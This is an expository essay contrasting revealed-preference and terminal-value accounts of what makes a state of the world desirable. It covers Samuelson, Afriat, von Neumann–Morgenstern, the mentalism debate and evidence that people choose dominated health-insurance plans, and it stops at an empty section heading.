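# Revealed preference and terminal values: two accounts of what makes a state of the world desirable

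## Two definitions of a desirable state of the world

Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers have two main ways to define when one state of the world is more desirable for a person than another. On the choice-based account, state X is more desirable for a person than state Y if she would choose X over Y. On the terminal-value account, X is more desirable if it does better on the features that directly make her life go well, whether or not she would choose it. These features, such as pleasure or friendship, have value that needs no more basic explanation.

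Most of the time the two accounts agree. A thirsty person picks water over nothing, and the water does her good. They disagree about a case that Hersch describes in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*: a smoker knows that she could quit, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, and smokes anyway because her will is weak. Suppose she buys a pack at a kiosk every morning. On the choice-based account, the future in which she has the pack is more desirable for her than the future in which she walks past, because she picks it. On the terminal-value account, the future in which she walks past is more desirable however often she buys a pack, assuming that the pleasure of smoking doesn't make up for the damage.

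On the revealed-preference account, a desirable future is just the one the smoker would choose, so it is a contradiction to say that she chose the worse of two futures for herself, yet she might say exactly that. The terminal-value account makes sense of her remark, but it requires someone to decide which features count and how heavily, and who may overrule the person whose life it is.

### The basic concepts

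A world-state is a complete description of how things are or will be, including everything the person might care about. Economists usually describe options as bundles of goods, but in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. "She prefers a dog to a cat" is also incomplete, because it doesn't say whether she could have both. A complete description would settle such questions, but nobody can write one out, and some philosophers would rather use smaller descriptions that cover only the aspects under consideration.

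The menu is the set of options open to an agent at a given choice, such as cigarettes, chewing gum or nothing at a kiosk. A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation of two things. A smoker, for example, might prefer cigarettes to gum. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what the agent picks when other options are on the menu. If the smoker buys cigarettes when she could have bought gum, she reveals a preference for cigarettes over gum. Her purchase doesn't show how she ranks cigars, which the kiosk doesn't stock.

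A utility function gives each world-state a number, with higher numbers for better or more preferred states. People often confuse "better" with "more preferred". A utility function that represents the smoker's revealed preferences might give 2 to the future with cigarettes and 1 to the future without. One that represents her well-being would give them 1 and 2 instead. Both are legitimate utility functions, but they rank the two futures in opposite orders. If the numbers only record an order, their size doesn't matter, so 100 and 7 would represent her preferences just as well as 2 and 1.

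Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference between ends and means with a shopper who wants chocolate. The shopper plans to drive to the supermarket to buy some, and so pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so the shopper takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza instead. The keys had instrumental value because they were worth having only for what they would lead to. The chocolate, or more strictly the pleasure of eating it, has terminal value because the shopper wants it for itself.

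The same story serves for expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose chocolate has a utility of 1, no chocolate has a utility of 0, and the drive has a 90 per cent chance of success. Driving then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. After the news, this falls to 0. The utility of chocolate is still 1, but the keys have lost their value because the probability of getting chocolate by driving is now 0.

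Well-being, finally, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether giving it is good for the donor is still an open question. Well-being is also different from health, which is plausibly one part of it, although the phrase "well-being clinic" suggests they are the same.

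### An exchange on LessWrong

Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, contrasted the two definitions in a thread titled *Tell LessWrong about your charitable donations*. One defended splitting donations between charities as a hedge, much as an investor spreads money over several stocks. The other replied that a purely altruistic donor has no reason to avoid risk, since a 50 per cent chance of doing some good is worth as much as the certainty of doing half as much. The first answered that many people are averse to risk, that this aversion is one of their terminal values, and that most would rather save 50 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 100.

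The objector granted that risk aversion is a stable feature of people's revealed preferences, but said that this doesn't make it something they value. It looked more like a rule of thumb that people would gladly drop if shown that doing so led to better outcomes. The hedger went back to Yudkowsky's definition of terminal values as those "desirable without conditioning on other consequences", and said that a liking for sure things seemed to fit it.

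In the next comment, the objector traced the disagreement to the word "desirable", which Yudkowsky's definition uses but does not explain. The hedger was interpreting it in terms of choice, as economists tend to. The objector countered that people often choose things that, in hindsight, served their needs poorly, and proposed treating terminal values as "irreducible terms in a utility function". These are features of a future world-state that directly affect the agent's well-being and cannot be expressed in more fundamental terms. If a person's values can be broken down into such terms in several ways, the simplest breakdown is the one to use. The hedger agreed that this summed up their disagreement but did not fully concede, suggesting that risk aversion might still be an irreducible term or a property of the utility function as a whole.

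The two forum comments carry no authority, and neither commenter offered evidence, but the exchange is useful because it contrasts the two definitions so clearly. It also leaves some questions open that are discussed in the academic literature.

The objector conceded that "well-being" is a loose term and that, strictly speaking, people don't have utility functions, because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (consistency conditions that an agent's preferences between gambles must meet before expected utility can represent them). The objector also conceded that getting an outcome one has chosen might itself be one of the irreducible terms. If having chosen one's life is part of what makes it go well, then the terminal-value account must include choice as part of what makes a state desirable, though not as the whole definition.

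The complaint about choices that serve us poorly "in retrospect" also needs to distinguish bad luck from mistakes. Someone who picks a well-reviewed restaurant and gets food poisoning was unlucky, but she made no mistake. Her case shows that the option she picked can be the worse one for her, but not that anything was wrong with her preferences, since she never preferred food poisoning to a good dinner.

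Yudkowsky's own example of a terminal value is saving his sister's life, which he wants for its own sake but which is hardly a feature of his own well-being. The objector narrowed the term, without saying so, from whatever an agent values for its own sake to whatever directly affects how the agent's life goes. The terminal-value account as defined above uses the objector's narrower sense.

### What a preference is, what it indicates, and what makes a life go well

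The smoker at her kiosk raises three questions that are easy to confuse. What does it mean to say that she prefers cigarettes? Can an observer infer anything from her purchases about what is good for her? What makes a life with or without cigarettes good for her?

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists such as Ken Binmore hold that preferences only describe patterns in people's choices and do not cause those choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. Hausman takes the mentalist side in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. He treats preferences in economics as the agent's own rankings of options, all things considered, and defends this view against Erik Angner and Johanna Thoma.

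The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of the mentalists' arguments. Two students with the same preferences about careers can enrol in different university courses because they have different beliefs about what the courses will lead to. People also have preferences between things they can't choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. A behaviourist can reply that people will report such preferences if asked, and that a report is also behaviour. None of these arguments are about well-being, though. Cigarettes may be bad for the smoker whether her preference for them is a state of mind or a pattern in her purchases.

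Whether choices are evidence of a person's good is a separate question. Hausman and McPherson (2009) claim in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. According to Hersch, choice is good evidence when the person has true beliefs about the alternatives, competently evaluates what is conducive to her well-being, and aims at her own well-being in choosing.

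Hersch's illustration is a drink with arsenic in it. A woman who knows that the drink would kill her, judges that dying would be bad for her, and is choosing for her own sake will refuse it. Her refusal is excellent evidence that the drink is bad for her, but the drink is bad because of the arsenic, not because she refuses it. It would be just as bad for her if she had never heard of arsenic and drank it.

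Each condition can fail. She may have false beliefs about the drink. She may be too frail to judge correctly whether death would be good for her. Or she may be right about both and drink it anyway, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains arsenic. The smoker also fails the last condition, though for a different reason. So does a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. She has made no mistake, but her choice is still poor evidence of what is good for her.

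Checking these conditions requires some prior idea of what is good for people, and Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures for life expectancy. When those measures and people's choices favour different policies, the argument gives no reason to follow the choices. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Both objections seem right as far as they go, and they leave choice as one source of evidence among several.

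Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, denies that satisfying a preference contributes to welfare by itself, and treats preferences only as evidence of welfare. Others, for example in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, hold that satisfying suitably informed preferences constitutes welfare. Hedonists identify welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain, and some other philosophers identify it with a list of goods.

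According to the choice-based account, desirability consists in choice. An economist can use purchase records to estimate what is good for shoppers without adopting this account, and she can still believe firmly in terminal values.

### From measured pleasure to observed choice

Before the twentieth century, economists largely agreed that people decide by pursuing pleasure. They defined preference by pleasure rather than by choice, so a person preferred X to Y if X gave her more pleasure. This is a terminal-value account in which pleasure is the only terminal value.

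According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should consider only the order in which people rank things, not how much more they like one than another. Preference became the basic notion, and utility became a number that represents it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found ways to recover magnitudes from people's preferences between gambles, but these were magnitudes of preference, not pleasure. Pareto's argument is a good reason to stop claiming to measure pleasure, but it gives no reason to think that a thing is good for someone because she picks it.

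John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and tried to rid economics of the psychology of pleasure, though they still thought of preferences as evaluations in people's minds. Psychologists were meanwhile growing suspicious of mental concepts in general, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone. Most economists never fully accepted this definition, and Samuelson himself may later have changed his mind.

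## How choices are turned into a ranking of states

After Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, economists needed a way to derive a ranking from a record of purchases. The record lists the bundle of goods a shopper bought at each set of prices. The basic inference, as described in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), is that a shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more reveals a preference for x over y.

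Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p, which is each price times each quantity, added up. She reveals a preference for x over y if she buys x and p·x ≥ p·y. If y would have been strictly cheaper, her preference for x must be strict, because she could have bought y and spent the change on improving it. (This assumes that some small improvement is always possible.)

### Chains of purchases

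Under Samuelson's test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who reveals a preference for x over y must not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Suppose that one week apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys one apple and two pears for 5. She could have bought two apples and one pear for 4, so she reveals a preference for the bundle (1, 2) over the bundle (2, 1). The next week apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. She buys two apples and one pear for 5 when she could have bought (1, 2) for 4, so she reveals the opposite preference. No ranking can place each bundle above the other, so no utility function fits her purchases.

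The arithmetic doesn't explain why she chose this way. Perhaps she was shopping for a guest in the second week, or her tastes changed, or she takes a high price as a sign of good fruit (in both weeks she bought more of the more expensive kind). Or the "shopper" may be two people, each of whom is consistent. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, household data often fail such tests, and economists have responded by modelling a household as several people with their own preferences who bargain over what to buy.

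The weak axiom compares bundles only in pairs, and so it misses some inconsistencies. Suppose a shopper has 2 coins a day and buys one piece of fruit at these prices:

| Day | Apple | Pear | Fig | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | apple |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | pear |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | fig |

On Monday she buys the apple when she could have bought the pear, which reveals that she prefers the apple to the pear. Tuesday's purchase reveals that she prefers the pear to the fig, and Wednesday's that she prefers the fig to the apple. She never contradicts herself about any pair, because each day the third fruit is too expensive. But her preferences form a circle, so no ranking can match them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker replaced the weak axiom with a strong axiom that forbids circles of any length. He showed that a consumer whose purchases obey it buys just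 what someone maximising a utility function would buy.

Samuelson's programme was meant to eliminate utility functions, but it became a set of tools for constructing them. He had set out to derive the laws of demand from observable behaviour, without mentioning utility. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that the weak axiom gave him all but one of those laws. The missing law was that, after compensation for lost purchasing power, the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as the price of coffee affects purchases of tea. In 1938 Samuelson wrote that he couldn't see that this symmetry was an important problem, particularly for someone willing to do without utility. But after Houthakker derived it from the strong axiom, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of the old utility theory.

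### Afriat's construction

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Real observers have a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what they could do with it. Number the purchases, and let xₜ be the bundle bought at prices pₜ. Afriat's theorem, in the form that Demuynck and Hjertstrand give, is that the following conditions stand or fall together:

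- Some utility function fits the data: whenever the shopper bought xₜ and could have afforded x, the function gives xₜ at least as high a number as x.
- The data satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a chain of purchases leads from xₜ down to xₛ, then xₛ did not cost more than xₜ would have cost when she bought xₛ.
- There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases, Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

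The generalised axiom is slightly weaker than Houthakker's because it lets a shopper be indifferent between bundles. In the inequalities, Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is what one more coin would have been worth to her on that occasion. The right-hand side is the extra cost of xₛ, converted into utility. If each additional coin is worth no more than the last, switching from xₜ to xₛ cannot raise her utility by more than that amount.

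The shopper who broke the weak axiom shows how the inequalities fail. At the first week's prices the other bundle was cheaper by 1, and the same was true in the second week, so the inequalities are:

U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁

U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂). Both λs are positive, so this is impossible.

A consistent shopper might buy two apples and two pears when each fruit costs 1, and three apples and no pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 3. On the first occasion she spends 4, and (3, 0) would have cost 3. On the second occasion she spends 3, and (2, 2) would have cost 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. So she reveals a preference for (2, 2) over (3, 0) and never the reverse. Afriat's inequalities are:

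U₂ − U₁ ≤ λ₁ × (3 − 4) = −λ₁

U₁ − U₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 3) = 5λ₂

Together they give λ₁ ≤ U₁ − U₂ ≤ 5λ₂. If both λs are 1 and U₂ is 0, U₁ can be any value from 1 to 5.

These numbers also determine a score for any bundle x that she never bought, which is the smallest value of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all her purchases t. With U₁ = 3, a bundle of a apples and b pears scores the smaller of a + b − 1 and a + 3b − 3, so (2, 2) scores 3 and (3, 0) scores 0. On each occasion, no bundle that she could have afforded scores higher than the one she bought.

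With U₁ = 1, the same recipe gives a + b − 3, which ranks bundles by how much fruit they contain. This function also fits her two purchases, but it ranks four apples above two apples and a pear, by 1 to 0, while the function with U₁ = 3 ranks two apples and a pear higher, by 2 to 1. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit, but no finite number of purchases would leave only one.

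Some features of the function also can't be tested with any such data. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that if any utility function fits a set of ordinary purchases, then so does one that rises smoothly as she gets more of everything, with each extra unit adding no more than the last. An economist can therefore assume such a function without contradicting the data already collected, but the assumption could lead to wrong predictions. This matters because economists usually fit a function to the menus where choices are on record in order to infer choices from other menus.

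These rankings are also rankings of bundles of goods, and a bundle is only a small part of a world-state. Researchers routinely study what people buy without looking at how much they work, or study groceries without looking at cars and refrigerators. To do this, they have to assume that the rate at which someone would trade apples for pears doesn't depend on what else she has. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe ways to test this assumption, but every test needs data on the other goods, and nobody has data on everything a person cares about.

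### Choices among gambles

In the example just worked, U₁ could be 1, 3 or 5, so it makes no sense to ask how much more the shopper prefers the mixed bundle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got more information out of preferences by including gambles among the options. They took the probabilities as given, whereas some later theorists derived those from preferences as well. Write pL + (1 − p)M for a gamble that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. Their conditions, in one common form, are:

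- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: she likes L at least as much as M if and only if she likes pL + (1 − p)N at least as much as pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0.

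Beck illustrates independence with hot drinks. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to the same toss with tea in place of coffee. Both tosses give her nothing on tails, so that outcome shouldn't affect her preference.

According to the theorem, an agent meets all of these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for a Celsius or Fahrenheit temperature scale.

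Suppose that coffee is her favourite, tea comes next and going without is worst, and that she is indifferent between tea for certain and a 70 per cent chance of coffee, with nothing otherwise. Give coffee a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The utility of tea must then equal the expected utility of the gamble:

U(tea) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If coffee had a utility of 100 and nothing had a utility of 20, tea would get 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. On both scales, the step from nothing to tea is 7/3 times the step from tea to coffee. In this sense, the differences between her utilities are meaningful.

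These utilities also predict her other choices. If she is offered either a 50 per cent chance of tea or a 40 per cent chance of coffee, she should take the chance of coffee, because its expected utility is 0.4 and the other's is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This follows from independence. She likes tea exactly as much as a 70 per cent chance of coffee, so she can swap one for the other in the first gamble, which makes it equivalent to a 35 per cent chance of coffee.

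It is tempting to read 0.7 as the finding that she enjoys tea 70 per cent as much as coffee. But she might enjoy it hardly less than coffee and be fond of gambling, or enjoy it much less and hate the thought of ending up with nothing. Her preferences would give 0.7 in both cases. The risk-averse donor on LessWrong can meet the conditions too. If saving 100 lives has a utility of 1 and saving none has 0, then saving 50 might have 0.8, which beats the 0.5 of an even chance of saving 100. The aversion to risk would then be a property of the utility function as a whole, as the donor suggested it might be. (People also break the conditions outright, and whether they are then making a mistake is a separate question.)

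### What the theorems prove

Houthakker's, Afriat's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorems all show that if someone's choices or preferences are consistent in a certain way, she acts as if she were maximising some function. The theorems allow an economist to compress a long list of purchases into one function, test whether any such function exists, and predict what the person will do next, but they don't establish that the function measures what is good for her.

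The smoker passes all the tests if she buys her pack whatever else the kiosk stocks and however the prices move. Afriat's method would then give her a well-behaved utility function that ranks the future with cigarettes highest. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* Hausman points out that people who consistently sought pain and suffering for themselves would satisfy the axioms just as well as people who looked after their own interests. He also warns against treating utility as a special good that everyone is really after. Saying that an agent maximises utility means only that she chooses the option she ranks highest among those she thinks are available. Her ranking may have little to do with her own interests. For example, she can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result won't affect her interests.

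Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, mentions fruitful applications of the theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. These studies show what the animals choose, but consistent choices alone don't show that an animal is pursuing its own good. A pigeon's choices are a guide to what is good for it only if something like Hersch's conditions holds for pigeons.

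### A spoonful of wasabi

An observer has to describe someone's options correctly even to conclude that she acts as if she were maximising something. Beck gives the example of a diner called Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who records only her behaviour will conclude that she prefers a spoonful of wasabi to an empty spoon, and will probably mispredict what she does at her next meal. To get her preference right, the observer has to know what she thought was on the spoon.

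How serious this problem is depends on what revealed preference theory is supposed to be. Beck separates a research programme, the tools described above, from two philosophical theses. The first is that economists should use no evidence except people's choices, and the second is the behaviourist claim that preferences are only patterns in choice. The wasabi example is a problem for the behaviourist claim, though not for the tools, because the claim implies that anyone who knew Sam's choices would know her preferences.

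Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that the thesis about evidence does not support the one about what preferences are. Even if economists can observe only choices, their theories can be about something else, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that the evidence open to a science usually grows over time, so economists have no good reason to exclude in advance what people say about themselves or what psychologists find out.

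Hausman has made the argument from belief for more than twenty years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. He thought its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a ban on mentioning states of mind. His later essay uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli but have opposite preferences. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed.

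Hausman uses games to argue, as with the lottery prizes, that people have preferences between things they can't choose between. Suppose Ann decides whether to lend Bob her car, and Bob, if he gets it, decides whether the two of them go to the coast or the mountains. Whether Ann should lend it depends on which destination she prefers and where she expects Bob to drive, but she doesn't choose the destination. If people have preferences only between things they choose between, Ann has no preference about the destination, and a game theorist can't write down the game, which requires a utility for each player at every outcome. Elections raise the same difficulty, because a voter's preference about who governs explains her vote, but she chooses only which box to tick.

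Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, offer a partial counterexample. They study games in which players move in turn and know the rules and each other's preferences, and they find conditions under which some set of preferences would explain the observed outcomes, with every player choosing well at every point in the game. So observed play can be evidence for or against claims about how Ann ranks the coast and the mountains. I think this is a good answer to the claim that such preferences are untestable. But it does little to support the view that preferences are choices, because the inference relies on Ann having preferences about outcomes she can't choose and correctly foreseeing what Bob will do.

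Hausman's remaining argument concerns what the axioms require of the things people rank. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends, as with the wood and the bricks, on the rest of the description, such as whether he has had a large dinner or is wearing a good suit that the second scoop might drip on. If his preferences are to be complete, transitive and the same in every context, the options must be whole world-states that differ in whether he eats one scoop or two. Hausman regards this as an idealisation, since nobody has a complete ranking of world-states. People also choose between things like ice creams, not between whole world-states.

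### Thoma's repair

Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) gives the best-developed recent defence of the behavioural view. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but tries to confine that knowledge to the description of the options. She calls this a limited mentalism and holds that it leaves preference itself "essentially behavioural". According to Beck, her proposal places two requirements on how economists describe an option. The description has to fit what the agent believes about her options, as long as those beliefs are consistent. It also has to include any feature the agent perceives that affects her behaviour, meaning that she would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent.

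On this view, preferences are still patterns of choice, actual or hypothetical, but the choices are between options as the agent sees them. Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado, so her preference is for avocado over an empty spoon, and the observer no longer expects her to ask for more wasabi. As far as Tony knew, Bella Napoli was the only option, so his choice revealed nothing about Vesuvio.

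People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. An economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice can leave the processes in a black box and apply the same mathematics to every consistent chooser. Thoma favours the approach for this reason, not out of a general suspicion of the mind.

Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be anything that people have in mind. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the cupboard on both days. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A model with only the options "coffee" and "tea" can't capture this, because she would seem to prefer each to the other. To get a consistent ranking, the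 flatmate must include the meeting in the options, along with the caffeine, the quality of this week's coffee, how much milk is left and whether she hopes to impress a tea drinker who is present. Thoma doubts that she ever forms an attitude to anything so complicated when she chooses a drink. Her attitudes are simpler, such as liking coffee and wanting to stay calm. If the detailed preference in the model is not in her mind, the simplest interpretation is that it describes a pattern in her behaviour.

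### Beck's and Hausman's answers

Beck's reply to the limited mentalism starts from the requirement about features that make a difference. The meeting goes into the description of the tea and the colour of the kettle stays out, because only the meeting changes what the agent drinks. The obvious explanation is that she cares about staying calm for the meeting and doesn't care about kettles. So Thoma's rule selects exactly the features that the agent's motives respond to. Other philosophers had already proposed describing options by the features that matter to the agent's preferences. Beck concludes that Thoma's rule is their proposal in different words, and that it uses the information about motives that Thoma hoped to avoid.

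This seems half right to me. An economist could find out which features belong in the description by changing what people believe about the meeting or the kettle and watching what they drink. She would need to know about their beliefs, but she wouldn't need a theory of their motives. However, she couldn't explain why the experiment came out as it did, and Beck's main complaint is that Thoma's account has no such explanation. How much that matters depends on whether one wants economics to forecast tea sales or to explain why a person drinks tea.

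Hausman objects that the repair gives up the main attraction of the behavioural view. If Vincent chose "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio was open" and Tony chose "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio was closed", nobody can tell what either chose by watching them eat. The observer has to find out what they believe, which Hausman thinks people can only do by relying on assumptions about what others want. Someone who sees Tony walk past Vesuvio must already know that he would rather eat there to take this as a sign that he thinks it is closed.

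Hausman replies to the coffee and tea example that finely described options are a problem for every account of preference. Thoma never chose between "coffee on a day without meetings, with plenty of milk" and its counterpart with tea. She drank coffee one day and tea the next. An economist who had watched her for months could still fail to predict that she would drink tea on a quiet morning because of a sore throat. Options that stay the same across all contexts are an idealisation, whether preferences are understood as mental states or as patterns of behaviour.

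Thoma can point out that she also counts hypothetical choices, which are plentiful. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose, not a choice. Suppose Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Saying that he would pick the toast attributes to him a present disposition to pick it if he came to believe that both were available. A disposition that depends on a belief is what Hausman means by a preference in the mind.

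Beck adds that both sides can treat the mind as a black box. Many philosophers identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On their view, a preference is whatever in a person turns beliefs into choices, and an observer can say that it exists without looking inside. In Thoma's case, the preference would be the whole mechanism that leads her to drink coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she isn't conscious of all of it.

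The other standard objection to the behavioural view is that it stops preferences from explaining choices. If someone's preference for coffee is just her choosing coffee, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations needn't cite causes and can also show how an event fits into a larger pattern. The economist Ian Little illustrated this idea in 1949 with a map of England, which explains the terrain even though it is made from nothing else.

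Beck thinks that economists want more than a map, and he asks what it would take to change a preference. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and therefore prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If preferences are choices, then a person who grabs her hand and forces it onto the tea has changed her preference, and her choice between the coin tosses should change too. Nobody expects it to, because whatever led her to choose coffee will still lead her to choose the toss for coffee. A defender might say that the preference is the whole pattern of choices, which one forced choice doesn't alter, and that a real change of preference would have to alter whatever produces the pattern. Beck replies that it is then hard to see how this view differs from the one that locates preferences in the mind.

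By this stage the two sides are quite close. Thoma allows beliefs into the description of options and counts hypothetical choices, while Hausman and Beck are content to leave the mechanism unexamined. Everyone accepts that a preference at least involves a readiness to choose one thing over another, given certain beliefs. Guala thinks a preference is nothing more than this. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, not behaviour or mental states, and that very different mechanisms can underlie them. Hausman concedes that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, and restricts his own view to human beings. On the narrower question of whether preferences could be choices alone, I think Hausman and Beck have the stronger case, because Thoma's own repair begins by adding something else.

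The choice-based account of desirability is compatible with any of these views of preference, but Sam's case is still a problem for it. She reached for the spoon, so if her choice settles what is desirable for her, the world-state in which she has a mouthful of wasabi is more desirable than the one in which she leaves the spoon alone. Thoma's repair avoids this result by redescribing what Sam chose. On this description, she ranked a future with avocado above a future without it, and her choice doesn't rank the future with wasabi, which is the one she got. To rank that future by choice, we would have to ask what she would have done if she had known what was on the spoon.

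## Evidence that people choose what serves them badly

Sam's spoonful of wasabi is an invented case, and a defender of the choice-based account could dismiss it if real people rarely made choices like hers. Economists and psychologists have looked hard for real examples. Their first difficulty is deciding what counts as a bad choice, because a good choice can have a bad result.

Suppose a bet offers a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 coins and a 40 per cent chance of losing 50. On average it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 coins. Someone who takes it and loses has had bad luck, and she would be right to take it again unless she needed the 50 coins for rent. A bet with a 40 per cent chance of winning 50 coins and a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 is worth 20 − 60 = −40 coins on average. Someone who takes that bet to make money has made a mistake, even if she wins.

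One person's result is weak evidence about whether she chose well, because luck also affects it. Researchers can address this by studying choices in which one option is worse however things turn out, or by comparing the results of enough people that luck averages out.

Luck aside, people's own choices can leave them worse off for several reasons. One is ignorance. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe Norman, who picks a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet. An economist would say that Norman prefers sweet apples to pears and has a false belief about this apple. Someone may also have all the facts but misjudge how she will feel, as when she moves to a sunny city expecting to be cheerful and soon stops noticing the weather. The smoker at the kiosk forecasts correctly but lacks self-control.

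People can also fall into a social trap, in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind has to stand to see the stage. Nobody sees any better than before, and everyone's feet hurt.

How much a study proves depends on the standard the researchers use to judge a choice bad. The evidence that is hardest to explain away comes from choices that leave people worse off no matter what they value.

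### Paying more for the same insurance

American employers often offer several health plans that differ in their deductible, which is the amount an employee pays towards her own medical bills each year before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose two plans cover the same treatment by the same doctors and pay everything above the deductible. One has a deductible of $1,000. The other has a deductible of $500, but costs $600 more a year in premiums. Leaving out the premium that both plans share, the employee pays:

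| Medical bills in the year | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $600 |
| $500 | $500 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The plan with the low deductible costs more in every row. Economists say the other plan dominates it. An employee can't justify choosing it by expecting to be ill or by disliking risk, because it leaves her poorer whether or not she gets ill.

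Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm who chose among health plans that differed only in premiums and in how they split the bills. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated, meaning that it left employees worse off than an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible, whatever their medical bills. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their extra spending came to 24 per cent of the premiums for the plans they chose. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most people who had chosen one didn't switch to a better plan the next year.

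The researchers then gave people hypothetical choices to find out why. People mostly didn't understand how the insurance worked. The length of the menu and an informed dislike of high deductibles weren't the main reasons.

Other firms offer such plans too. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms, across a wide range of medical needs, with an expected saving that is typically over $500 a year. These figures describe what employers offer and don't measure how many employees at those firms take the worse plan.

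Even here, "worse whatever one values" is slightly too strong. An employee with no savings might prefer losing $50 a month in pay to risking a sudden $1,000 bill, and another might enjoy knowing that her deductible is low. Any choice can be made to look sensible by adding enough features like these to the description of the plans. But if most of the employees misunderstood their insurance, it is hard to believe that they were knowingly paying for these benefits.

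### Paying not to go to the gym

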